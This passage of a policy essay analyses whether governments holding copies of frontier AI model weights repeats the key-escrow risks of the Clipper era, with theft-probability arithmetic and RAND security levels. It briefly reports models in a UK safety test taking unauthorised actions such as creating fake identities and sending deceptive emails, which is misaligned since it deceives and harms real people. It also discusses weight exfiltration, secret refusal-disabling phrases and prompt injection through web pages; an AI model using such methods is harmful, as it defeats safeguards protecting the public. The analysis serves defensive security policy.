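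Because Venado has no connection to the internet, OpenAI cannot monitor the model remotely, as it does ChatGPT. Instead, the company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. These measures give OpenAI some say over how the lab uses the model, but they depend on the lab's cooperation. When they announced the project, OpenAI and the lab did not explain who could copy the weights, whether the lab encrypts them in storage, or what happens to them when a newer model replaces o3.

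### A bill that would let an agency request weights

OpenAI agreed to the Los Alamos installation, but under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a developer would not be able to refuse. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over, on request, whatever materials the programme needed. The bill lists what these might include:

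- the model's code
- its training data
- "model weights or other adjustable parameters"
- the software that runs it
- details of its training and architecture

The department would not have to request all of this, and could run many tests without the weights. If it did request everything, it would have a complete working model. A thief who broke into the department's files might then find the weights and the architecture in the same place.

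The penalties would make refusal impractical. A developer that did not comply could not sell or release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is roughly what it costs to develop a leading system. The duty could begin before a model is finished, because the bill counts anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer.

S. 2938 contains no rules for protecting the weights. It does not cover where the department would store a model, who could open the file or when the department would have to delete it. Clipper's designers, by contrast, specified two escrow agents, double-locked safes and a procedure for erasing keys after use. The bill's programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not require the department to return or destroy what it had collected. General federal rules on information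 security would still apply, and the department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. Congress could also add specific protections before passing the bill.

### Thirty days of "access"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would use it to give the government "access to covered frontier models", meaning models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

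The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, so the government may get access well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

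The order does not mention weights. "Access" could mean a copy of the weights on a government server or an account on the developer's server. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few rural hospitals could run such a model themselves, so "access" in that passage almost certainly means hosted access. The passage on early government access requires protection against "insider-risk", which would make sense for either arrangement.

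The framework itself might settle the matter, but the White House has not published it. Officials went through it with a small group of companies on 4 August 2026, and *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. During the review, the models would be stored in "high-security environments" with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. The framework covers only closed models, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

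These details fit two arrangements. In one, the developer sends a copy of the weights to a secure government site. In the other, the developer keeps the weights, secures them, and gives officials access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the limit on employees to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the second arrangement seems somewhat more likely, since a developer would need such a limit for the machines its staff normally use. However, the government could still hold a second copy under that limit, so it is not publicly known whether developers hand over their weights.

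Attempts to get the document have failed so far. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 60 pages it withheld on 30 October, which include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. One of the exemptions the government invoked for the framework protects classified information.

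Clipper's cipher was secret, but its standard and escrow procedures were public, so outsiders could criticise them. Nobody outside the process can examine the 2026 framework in the same way. Nolan found that some campaigners for stronger AI rules and some opponents of regulation criticised the secrecy. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

It is also unclear whether other governments could receive the models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that nobody had explained whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with those governments. If the framework involves copies, the answer will affect how many exist.

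### Britain, China and published weights

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading American models. In tests in July 2026, it gave models internet access and turned off some safeguards against cyberattacks. Two of the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, as Nolan reports.

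The tests with safeguards turned off show that a government can get much more than ordinary public access, but they do not show that the British institute had the weights. A developer can disable its outer safeguards for one customer while keeping the model on its own servers.

Custody is hardly an issue for many Chinese models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of powerful models, so any government, including China's, can download them, and no one needs to steal them. This may be one reason the US framework excludes open models, though Nolan notes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese releases that most worry Washington.

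It is unclear whether any Chinese agency holds a copy of an unpublished model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that serve the public to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide "necessary" technical support. An official could perhaps use that duty to request weights, but the rules do not mention weights.

### What a government might want a copy for

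Of the four main reasons people give for a government to hold weights, testing and classified use have clear support in these cases. Continuity and emergency control are easy to imagine but have much less official backing.

| Purpose | Where it appears | What a copy adds to hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | S. 2938 and Executive Order 14409 | Officials can examine and retrain the model without the developer |
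| Classified use | Los Alamos | The model can work on a network with no outside connection |
| Continuity, if the developer fails or withdraws the model | Neither the bill nor the order | The government can keep running the version it has |
| Emergency control | S. 2938, indirectly | The government can run the model itself, but cannot stop the developer's copy |

Whatever its original reasons for wanting the model, Los Alamos could in principle keep running o3 on Venado if OpenAI went bankrupt or ended the partnership, although the contract might forbid it and nobody would supply a better version. A copy kept in storage but not running could provide the same backup.

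One form of emergency control is taking over a model's operation, for which a government would need the weights. S. 2938 comes closest to this. It directs the Energy Department to study what to do if AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas seems likely to arise, with "potential nationalization" among the options. The bill requires only proposals and gives the department no power to seize a company or its models.

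The other meaning is stopping a model that is causing harm, and a copy does not help with that. On 12 June 2026 the White House told Anthropic by letter that two of its models, Fable and Mythos, would be subject to sweeping export controls. A source quoted by Axios said the government had worked with the company on testing Fable before its release and had explicitly approved it. The letter arrived at about 5.30 pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. Officials could stop the model that quickly because Anthropic obeyed them, and a government copy of the weights would have given them no extra power over the company's copy.

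### Export controls and use restrictions

Several writers in 2026 compared disputes over AI with those over encryption in the 1990s. They include Lee, Loring and Ryan, the lawyers who described Clipper as a mandatory backdoor. The comparisons mostly concern two disputes involving Anthropic, neither of which was about a stored copy of its weights.

One dispute was over export controls. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, after copies spread to other countries over the internet. They dropped the case in January 1996. Software companies often made a weak version for export and a stronger one for American customers, and complained that foreign competitors could sell strong encryption to everyone.

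The complaint about competitors applies fairly well to AI. If American developers cannot serve foreign customers, those customers can turn to Chinese models that anyone may download. But this complaint concerns who may use a product and the harm a ban would do, so it would apply equally if the US government held no weights or a copy of every model. The case for export controls does bear on custody, because a government that restricts a model as dangerous in foreign hands must also accept that the theft of its own copy would be serious.

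Governments can also use export rules as leverage. In late 1996 the US government moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies sell products with 56-bit keys abroad for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. A government could similarly require a company to hand over a model's weights before allowing its release. Conner already calls the US arrangements a de facto licensing system. There is no public evidence that officials have made such a demand. Whether it would be legal is a separate question from whether the copy would be safe.

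In the other dispute, in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift restrictions on how the military could use its models. An Anthropic policy quoted in the comments on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* allowed selected government customers to use the company's models to analyse foreign intelligence, but still prohibited uses such as designing weapons and domestic surveillance.

This resembles the government's deal with AT&T at the start of the Clipper story, when the government also wanted a company to supply a product on the government's terms. But the Pentagon's demand did not depend on who held the weights. Anthropic could have lifted every restriction while keeping the model on its own servers, and a contract could still limit how an agency uses a copy it holds. At Los Alamos, for example, the government has the weights, but OpenAI still helps review what the lab does with them.

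The disputes over export controls on AI and the Pentagon's demand also don't settle whether a government's copy would be safe. A government that was wrong in both disputes might still be able to guard a dormant copy well, and a spy or an employee could still steal the copy if the government was right in both.

Few if any of the comparisons made in 2026 deal directly with custody of model weights. The cryptographers' 1997 and 2015 reports do not either, because they concern encrypted data and came before governments held copies of leading AI models. Applying their six premises to model weights is therefore an inference, and each premise needs to be tested against how models work.

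## Which steps of the cryptographers' argument carry over to model weights?

The argument against key escrow applies more strongly to some government copies than to others, depending on what the government does with them. Two hypothetical cases show the range. In both, a developer gives an agency a copy of the same model's weights, a two-terabyte file, and keeps serving its customers from its own computers.

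In the vault case, the agency encrypts the weights file, stores it on offline drives in a safe, and splits the decryption key among five officials, any three of whom can together recover it. This copy is dormant, meaning nobody loads the model unless the developer collapses or an emergency arises.

In the shared case, the agency keeps a running copy of the model on a classified cluster, and staff from several agencies use it every day. The closest real example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the 2,560 main processors of the Venado supercomputer serve three laboratories, although all three belong to the same branch of the Energy Department.

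### Premise 1: access works for whoever obtains it

This premise carries over fully, because running a model has the same form as decryption. If f is the layout of the network, w the weights and x a request, the answer y is:

y = f(w, x)

The formula's output does not depend on who is using the model, just as a key works for anyone who holds it. The developer's checks on users are not part of w.

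In one respect the premise is stronger for weights, since a thief who has them does not also need to obtain encrypted data.

A thief still needs machines to run the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends running its Kimi K3 model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors that do the calculations. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on how countries can keep their access to advanced AI, cites this guidance and calls possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient" for running a model as a fallback. But Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, notes that hobbyists run models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs. Both can be true, because a hobbyist can tolerate slower answers than a service with thousands of users can.

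A thief without enough machines could rent them, but cloud companies can check who their customers are and log what they do. A foreign state with its own data centre would avoid those checks.

Encryption protects the vault copy better than the shared copy. Someone who steals the drives gets only encrypted data and needs three of the five officials' key shares to recover the weights. Premise 1 then applies to the key shares, because any three will work for anyone who collects them.

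### Premise 2: it must be ready for frequent use by many people

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues described the conflict an escrow agent faces between keeping its keys secret for years and producing them within hours. An agency that expects to open its vault of model weights once a year, or never, avoids this conflict because it can keep the key offline and split it. Neumann and his co-authors thought this impractical when the police need keys quickly.

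The premise would regain some force if the agency wanted to keep the vault up to date, because each new model would require another delivery, with more people handling the drives and the key.

The shared case is harder, because the weights can't stay encrypted while the model is working. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a server loads the weights into the accelerators' memory when it starts and leaves them there, since every answer requires reading them. Some accelerators have hardware protections, called confidential computing, that encrypt data travelling between chips and stop unauthorised software from reading the memory. But the memory still holds the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone with physical access to the hardware might therefore be able to copy them. In an earlier experiment cited in *CloakLM*, researchers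 reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a computer and its accelerator.

Jain and colleagues were mainly concerned with rented cloud servers, where strangers may share the building and the network. A classified cluster keeps strangers out, but technicians still work on it. CloakLM, the defence they propose, scatters the weights across memory so that they are hard to reassemble from a raw copy. It does not protect against someone who controls the server's operating system, as an administrator may.

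Even so, the shared case meets only part of the premise. Each time the police use an escrowed key, somebody has to release it or decrypt data with it, which creates another chance for mistake or fraud. A scientist who queries a model never handles the weights. The US national laboratories have about 15,000 scientists, according to OpenAI, and all of them could use one running copy while only a few administrators had access to the file. The risk grows much more with the number of administrators, machines and sites than with the number of questions.

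A security design can take advantage of this difference. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose keeping weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are large and answers are small. Suppose the enclave can send out one megabit per second. That is enough for about 20,000 words of answers each second, but the whole model would take six months:

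2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

Over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second, the same theft would take 27 minutes. On the slower connection, a thief could cut the time to 46 days by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, probably with some loss of quality. The thief would also have to use that whole connection, and the other users would notice when their answers stopped arriving.

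How the agencies share the model therefore matters more than how many of them use it. Five agencies can send requests to a single running copy in one enclave, but if each insists on its own cluster, there will be five copies with five sets of administrators.

### Premise 3: it adds complexity to every user's system

This premise mostly fails for model weights. An escrow requirement would have changed the software of everyone it covered. A developer can supply a copy for a government vault by handing over a file, without changing its app, its servers or the model that answers customers' questions.

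Ending the government's access through Clipper by removing the escrow feature would have meant redesigning the chip and every product that contained it. In the vault case, the agency could give up its access by destroying its drives, without any change to customers' software.

A backdoor in a shared encryption system is part of what everyone uses, so an attacker who finds it can reach all the users through it. A government copy of model weights is a separate object, kept elsewhere. An attacker who breaks into the place where the copy is stored gets the model, but is no closer to the developer's servers or to anyone's conversations.

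In a keynote speech that Signal published, the speaker argued that nobody can put a backdoor in one part of a network without corrupting the rest, so a British law could endanger Belarus's government-in-exile. This is true of a messaging network, because people in both countries rely on the same software, but it does not apply to a copy of model weights on a drive in a London safe, which people in Belarus do not rely on.

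The premise still partly holds. The developer needs a way to export a complete, working model, and someone could misuse that process to copy it. One supervised delivery adds little risk, but a law requiring regular deliveries from every developer would add more. In the shared case, the agencies also have to run a complex system of their own, including updating its software and repairing its hardware. Flaws in that system could expose the weights and the agencies' work, but not the developer's other customers.

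### Premise 4: one theft exposes very many people

A single theft of model weights could still do widespread harm. Keys stolen from an escrow agent expose the data of the agent's users. Stolen weights expose nobody's data, apart from fragments of training data that the model may have memorised, but they give the thief a capability to use against whomever the thief chooses.

The theft of a model could harm people who never used it. A hospital that does no business with any AI company could be the target of a cyberattack that a stolen model helped to plan, just as WannaCry disrupted British hospitals that had no connection with the NSA. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, predicts that the theft of weights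 would complicate international coordination on AI, as well as spread dangerous capabilities.

This change affects who has a reason to object. Buyers had reason to refuse Clipper phones because the extra risk fell on them, and their refusal was a major reason the scheme failed. Customers of an AI company have little reason to leave if an agency keeps a copy of the weights in a vault. The risk falls on the general public, who cannot protect themselves by choosing another product.

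With model weights, there is also one less way to limit the damage from a theft. An escrow agent could use a separate key for each user, so that one stolen key would expose only one person. A developer can't divide a model like that, because all its customers use the same weights and a thief needs to steal them only once. The added harm from a theft depends on what the model can do that freely downloadable models cannot.

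A stolen copy also puts the developer's customers at some risk. The public service may run the same weights, so a thief could search the copy at leisure for requests that get around the model's refusals. Some of those requests might also work on the public service, or on customers' AI agents if the thief hid them in web pages and emails.

A running copy of the weights receives officials' questions and documents, and someone who broke into the cluster might steal those along with the weights. A dormant copy has no users and so holds no such data. At a weapons laboratory, the questions alone could interest a foreign intelligence service. A running copy therefore carries a risk for its official users like the one cryptographers described, because a break-in can expose their own data.

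### Premise 5: the damage is hard to undo

The owner of a stolen key can usually replace it. In 2011 thieves stole secret keys from RSA, a security company whose electronic tokens generated login codes for its customers' staff. Issuing tokens with new keys would make the stolen keys useless for future logins. Replacing a stolen escrow key at least protects new messages.

Model weights have no equivalent, because the developer cannot disable a stolen copy. This makes premise 5 stronger for weights than for keys.

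In another way it is weaker, because a model loses value as better ones appear, while an old medical record may stay sensitive for life. Muffett goes further and argues that guarding weights is pointless. He compares them with the source code of the Unix operating system, which AT&T restricted for about 20 years while people at universities passed copies around. The secrecy stopped mattering once Linux, a free alternative, was good enough to replace Unix.

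The comparison works better for a company's commercial lead than for public safety. If everyone can eventually download an equally capable model, the thief loses the advantage, but that doesn't undo any attacks carried out in the meantime or give others back the time they could have used to prepare.

Deletion is the only remedy that works equally well for keys and weights, provided it happens before a theft. Abelson and colleagues noted that destroying a key ends the risk of its theft. An agency could likewise delete its copy of each old model when a new one arrived, so that a break-in would expose only one model.

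The risk of theft conflicts with one of the main reasons for a government to keep a copy, which is that another government might cut off the supply. *Sovereign by necessity* gives this reason when it advises countries that depend on foreign AI to keep weights they have obtained lawfully. But its advice concerns openly published weights, for which theft is not a worry. If a government applied it to secret weights, its collection would become a more attractive target for thieves with every addition.

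Recovery is impossible in both cases, but the loss may be discovered sooner in one than in the other. A cluster in daily use produces logs that could reveal the loss if somebody reads them. A vault that nobody opens could stay compromised for years, so its guards would need to check seals and inventories even when nobody wanted the model. The shared copy is also likely to be a newer model, since its users will ask for upgrades.

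### Premise 6: other governments will demand the same

This forecast is about politics and trade and does not depend on the technology, so it is as strong for weights as for keys.

### Is an extra copy a backdoor or a custody problem?

People who oppose government copies can argue that every additional holder of a dangerous secret makes everyone less safe, because a thief only needs to defeat the most careless holder. Muffett quotes RAND's advice to developers, which includes keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A government copy increases both the number of systems that hold the weights and the number of people who can access them.

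The number of organizations holding OpenAI's weights has already grown. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only to its partner Microsoft, and that outsiders used the most capable ones through an interface (VentureBeat, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). Nineteen months later, it delivered o3 to Los Alamos.

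*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to keep the number of copies small. If countries agreed to limit what they do with AI, inspectors would have to monitor every place where a model runs, and a country could evade them with one secret copy. The paper suggests confining the weights to the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others.

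According to Monteiro, critics of exceptional access reframed the encryption debate from "security vs. privacy" to "security vs. security", because access that helps the police also exposes citizens and the state to attack. Opponents of government copies of model weights can also use this argument. An agency may want a copy for national defence, but if that copy were stolen, it could arm the country's enemies.

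Against this, one can argue that guarding the government's copy is an ordinary custody problem, like guarding war plans or the design of a nuclear weapon. States have long held secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A backdoor is a way around a protection that other people rely on, and in the vault case the agency has not gone around anything, since the developer knowingly gave it the file.

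The cryptographers' reasoning partly supports this view. Neumann and colleagues wrote that simple requirements can have simple solutions, such as a door lock, and that access to encrypted data was difficult because its requirements were complex and nearly contradictory. Keeping one file in one room and rarely opening it is a simple requirement. Abelson and colleagues also accepted that businesses might keep backup keys for their own stored data, because a few people who know each other can manage such keys locally.

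Recent work on protecting weights also treats this as a custody problem. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out protections meant to withstand an operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Much of the draft comes from US rules for government rooms that hold classified intelligence, including double-door entrances, shielding against stray radio signals, and a requirement that nobody work alone in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, and say the companies may need the government's help.

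*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reaches a similar view, after consultation with more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere. It warns that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. Its top ten priorities include confidential computing and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, either of which an agency could use as well as a company. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells AI security services.

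A government copy of the weights would be in addition to the developer's, so thieves could still target the developer's servers however well the government protected its own. If companies cannot yet keep out the best-equipped spies, an agency with long experience of classified work might be better at guarding weights. But it would reduce the overall risk only if it also helped the developer improve its security, which it could do without having a copy.

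The opponents' argument cannot by itself rule out a government copy, because it applies to every extra copy, including one that a developer puts in a second data centre or on a cloud company's machines. Developers make such copies because the benefits seem worth the added risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that AI developers obtain official approval for their models much as aircraft makers do, accepts that a regulator may need privileged access. It recommends that the regulator set up information and personnel security before the scheme begins.

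The opponents are therefore right that an extra copy adds risk, but as their critics point out, it is not the kind of risk that made cryptographers reject escrow. Calling the vault a backdoor wrongly suggests that it endangers the developer's customers through the product they use. It also suggests that no amount of care could make the copy acceptably safe, which the cryptographers never showed for a stored file.

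### When a government asks for a way in

A government might instead require a developer to build a hidden entry point into the public model, such as a secret phrase that turns off its refusals. Or it could require a standing connection to the developer's servers, through which officials could read customers' conversations or change how the model answers. Either would create a vulnerability in a shared system, so the 1997 and 2015 arguments would apply almost unchanged.

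The secret phrase works for anyone who learns it, as a stolen key does (premise 1). Officials who regularly use it have to type it into computers and send it over networks, which gives others more chances to learn it (premise 2). It is present wherever the model runs, and the developer has to make sure that it has no other effect (premise 3). A single leak affects the whole service (premise 4). Outside reviewers would also struggle to find the phrase, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than code that a person can read.

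Premise 5 is weaker in this case because a developer that discovers the leak can withdraw the model from its own servers within hours, whereas a phone maker may be unable to fix phones people already own. The developer still cannot undo what people did with the phrase before then.

The 2015 report explicitly covers systems that give direct access to readable data, as well as those that give access to encrypted data, so its analysis applies to a standing government connection. Its example is Google, where Chinese agents hacked into a database of people under surveillance, presumably to learn which of their spies the United States had identified. The report also describes how the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one that manufacturers submitted. An AI company's servers process customers' questions and files in readable form,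 so a flaw in a government connection could expose that data in a similar way.

A demand aimed at one person can create this kind of risk for many. Monteiro describes how the FBI obtained an order for an email provider's private encryption keys to intercept Edward Snowden's connection. The same keys protected other customers' connections to the provider, so anyone who held them could try the same attack on those customers.

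A government connection creates a security risk when it reaches other customers' data or the controls that affect those customers. An account that only lets officials ask a model questions does not create this risk, because it makes them customers with hosted access.

Galligan blurs this difference in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, an essay about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He argues that a version of Claude without the usual restrictions would be a backdoor, because others could steal it, copy it or demand their own. He lists several forms it might take, including a separately trained model, a switch for changing when the model refuses requests, and access controls that bypass the logs.

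A separately trained model is an extra copy. Stealing it would save a thief from having to remove the refusals, but removing them may not be hard. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post about published models, says that adapting one for a specialised use can cost as little as $200, although the largest models would cost more. If the switch and the missing logs are part of the software that serves everyone, however, an intruder could use them against ordinary customers, and Galligan's comparison with encryption is sound.

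He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because encryption either holds or fails while a model's restrictions are never fully reliable. He thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous, since every government will want one. But the difference could equally mean an exception adds less risk, because determined users can sometimes get past the restrictions anyway.

Some policymakers have proposed that the makers of AI chips build in a way to disable them remotely, which would be a clearer example of a hole. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites Clipper as a reason not to do this. The company has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, and its account of Clipper is imprecise. It writes that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system, but Blaze's attack only helped users evade wiretaps. The basic comparison still holds. The same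 kinds of chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so an attacker who took over the disabling feature could harm people who had nothing to do with AI. A government copy of a model's weights would not add such a feature to anyone's equipment.

The verdicts below apply to the two government copies, and not to a hidden entry point or a standing connection.

| Premise | Verdict for weights | Dormant copy in a vault | Running copy shared by agencies |
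|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access works for whoever obtains it | Carries over fully | Thief needs the drives and three key shares | Thief needs to copy the weights from memory or storage |
| 2. It must be ready for frequent use by many people | Depends on the copy | Fails | Holds for machines and administrators, but not for ordinary users |
| 3. It adds complexity to every user's system | Mostly fails | Customers' product unchanged | Customers' product unchanged; agencies run a complex system |
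| 4. One theft exposes very many people | Changes form | Spreads a capability | Spreads a capability; may expose officials' data |
| 5. The damage is hard to undo | Stronger in one way, weaker in another | No way to revoke it; the model ages | No way to revoke it; the model is probably newer |
| 6. Other governments will demand the same | Does not depend on the technology | Same | Same |

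## How much does one more copy add to the risk of theft?

A government copy gives thieves a second place to steal a model's weights. The added risk depends on how well the developer and the government each guard their copy. These calculations use basic probability to combine the two risks of theft, but the percentages are illustrative because nobody has published a reliable estimate of either risk.

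### Adding up the risks

Let d be the chance that somebody steals the developer's copy while the model is still worth stealing, and g the chance that somebody steals the government's. If the two risks are independent, a theft at one site makes a theft at the other neither more nor less likely. Both copies then stay safe with probability (1 − d)(1 − g), so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − d)(1 − g)

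Without the government copy, the chance would be d. The copy therefore adds g(1 − d).

Suppose d is 10% and g is 5%:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

The government copy adds 4.5 percentage points rather than 5 because thieves might have stolen the weights from the developer anyway. If d, the chance of theft from the developer, is 50%, the total risk is 52.5% and the same government copy adds only 2.5 points.

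Extra copies can do harm even when developers have poor security, because developers are trying to improve, and the government copy matters more as they succeed. If d fell to 1%, a government copy with a 5% risk would raise the total to about 6%, six times the developer's risk alone.

The number of governments matters too. If ten governments each hold a copy with a 5% risk, and d is 10%:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95^10) ≈ 46%

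Even if each of the ten cut its risk to 1%, the total would be about 19%. The risk also grows the longer a copy is kept. One copy with a 5% risk each year has a 40% chance of being stolen over ten years, which is a reason to delete copies that nobody needs.

Under the formula, two thefts are no worse than one. That is right if the same thief steals both copies, since a second copy of the same file adds nothing. (A thief who robs two escrow agents, by contrast, can read the messages of both agents' users.) But if a criminal gang steals one copy and a hostile state steals the other, the harm is greater than under the formula.

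### Shared suppliers, shared staff and deliveries

The two risks are probably not fully independent. In general, the government copy adds g − b, where b is the chance that thieves get both copies. With independent risks of 10% and 5%, b is 0.5%, so the government copy adds 4.5 points. If both sites use the same network equipment, and a flaw in it raises b to 4% while d and g stay the same, the government copy adds only 1 point, because most thieves who could steal it could also have stolen the developer's copy.

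Sharing a supplier, though, may also raise d and g. RAND notes that states and other large organisations invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software, because they can exploit one flaw in many operations with little extra effort. OpenSSL alone had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. If a developer and an agency run the same product, an attacker has more reason to look for a flaw in it.

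The sites may also share staff. An engineer who installs and maintains the model at an agency may have access to the developer's copy too, so a spy service could reach either copy by bribing or blackmailing one person. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed on how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A government copy needs its own administrators, which makes it harder to keep the number that low.

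Deliveries between the sites add a third opportunity for theft. If each delivery has a 1% risk, one delivery raises the total in the first example from 14.5% to 15.4%, and twelve raise it to about 24%. Encrypting the weights in transit would greatly reduce the risk of each delivery, provided the key travelled separately.

### How long it takes to move a trillion weights

An 80-bit key like Clipper's fits into 20 letters and digits. An employee could memorise it or photograph it on a screen. Weights are far bigger. Even if a developer compresses a model of a trillion weights to one byte each, half the size assumed earlier, the file has 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a good home internet connection, would take:

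8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

The key would take less than a millionth of a second.

RAND expects the large size of model weights to make theft easier to notice or prevent. An escrowed key is small, so it is more like the know-how behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can leak through a glimpse of somebody's screen.

The weight enclave proposed by Thiergart and colleagues relies on this difference in size by limiting how fast data can leave. RAND recommends hardware-enforced limits of this kind as a defense against leading intelligence agencies, but its experts had a "heated debate" about them. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would disrupt legitimate work.

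A thief can also stay below a limit to avoid attention. Sending the file over only 1% of the 100-megabit connection would take about 93 days. That gives the guards time to discover the theft, but several intruders in earlier government breaches went unnoticed for longer.

Traffic limits do little against an insider with a disk, because the data never crosses the network boundary. A pocket-sized drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy the trillion-byte file in 33 minutes. Preventing this kind of theft requires physical security, and RAND's measures include banning personal devices near the machines, inspecting equipment and supervising everyone who enters. An agency that receives its weights on disks must make an exception for the courier, and an insider could try to exploit it.

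### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of d and g usually start from five security levels that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined each level by the most capable attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate upper limit for one operation |
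|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

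SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

These levels do not translate directly into d or g. RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading agencies, but gives no percentage. The risk also depends on the number of attempts. A site that defeats 99% of such operations still has about a 10% chance of losing its weights if attackers make ten independent attempts over the model's useful life. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 of these operations a year in total across all their targets.

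One of the 38 methods is to steal an additional, less secure copy. RAND warns that such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. If a developer at SL4 gives a copy to an agency at SL2, that copy is not reliably protected against crime syndicates or insiders.

### How well developers guard their weights

Developers do not publish enough about their security for outsiders to assign them a level with confidence. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, first author on the draft SL5 standard, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. If she was right, most leading developers could not reliably keep out a top intelligence agency.

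Two assessments from 2026 are consistent with hers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who apply RAND's levels to the methods behind AI models, think most leading developers may already follow many of the practices in the lowest levels. They expect the top two levels to require major changes to how a company works, possibly with government support. Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it is still widening. The experts they consulted gave top priority to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

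Both known leaks of leading models involved copies that a developer had given to outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. The recipients were not governments and had nothing like a classified network, but the cases still show that a developer's own security does not protect a copy held by a less careful recipient.

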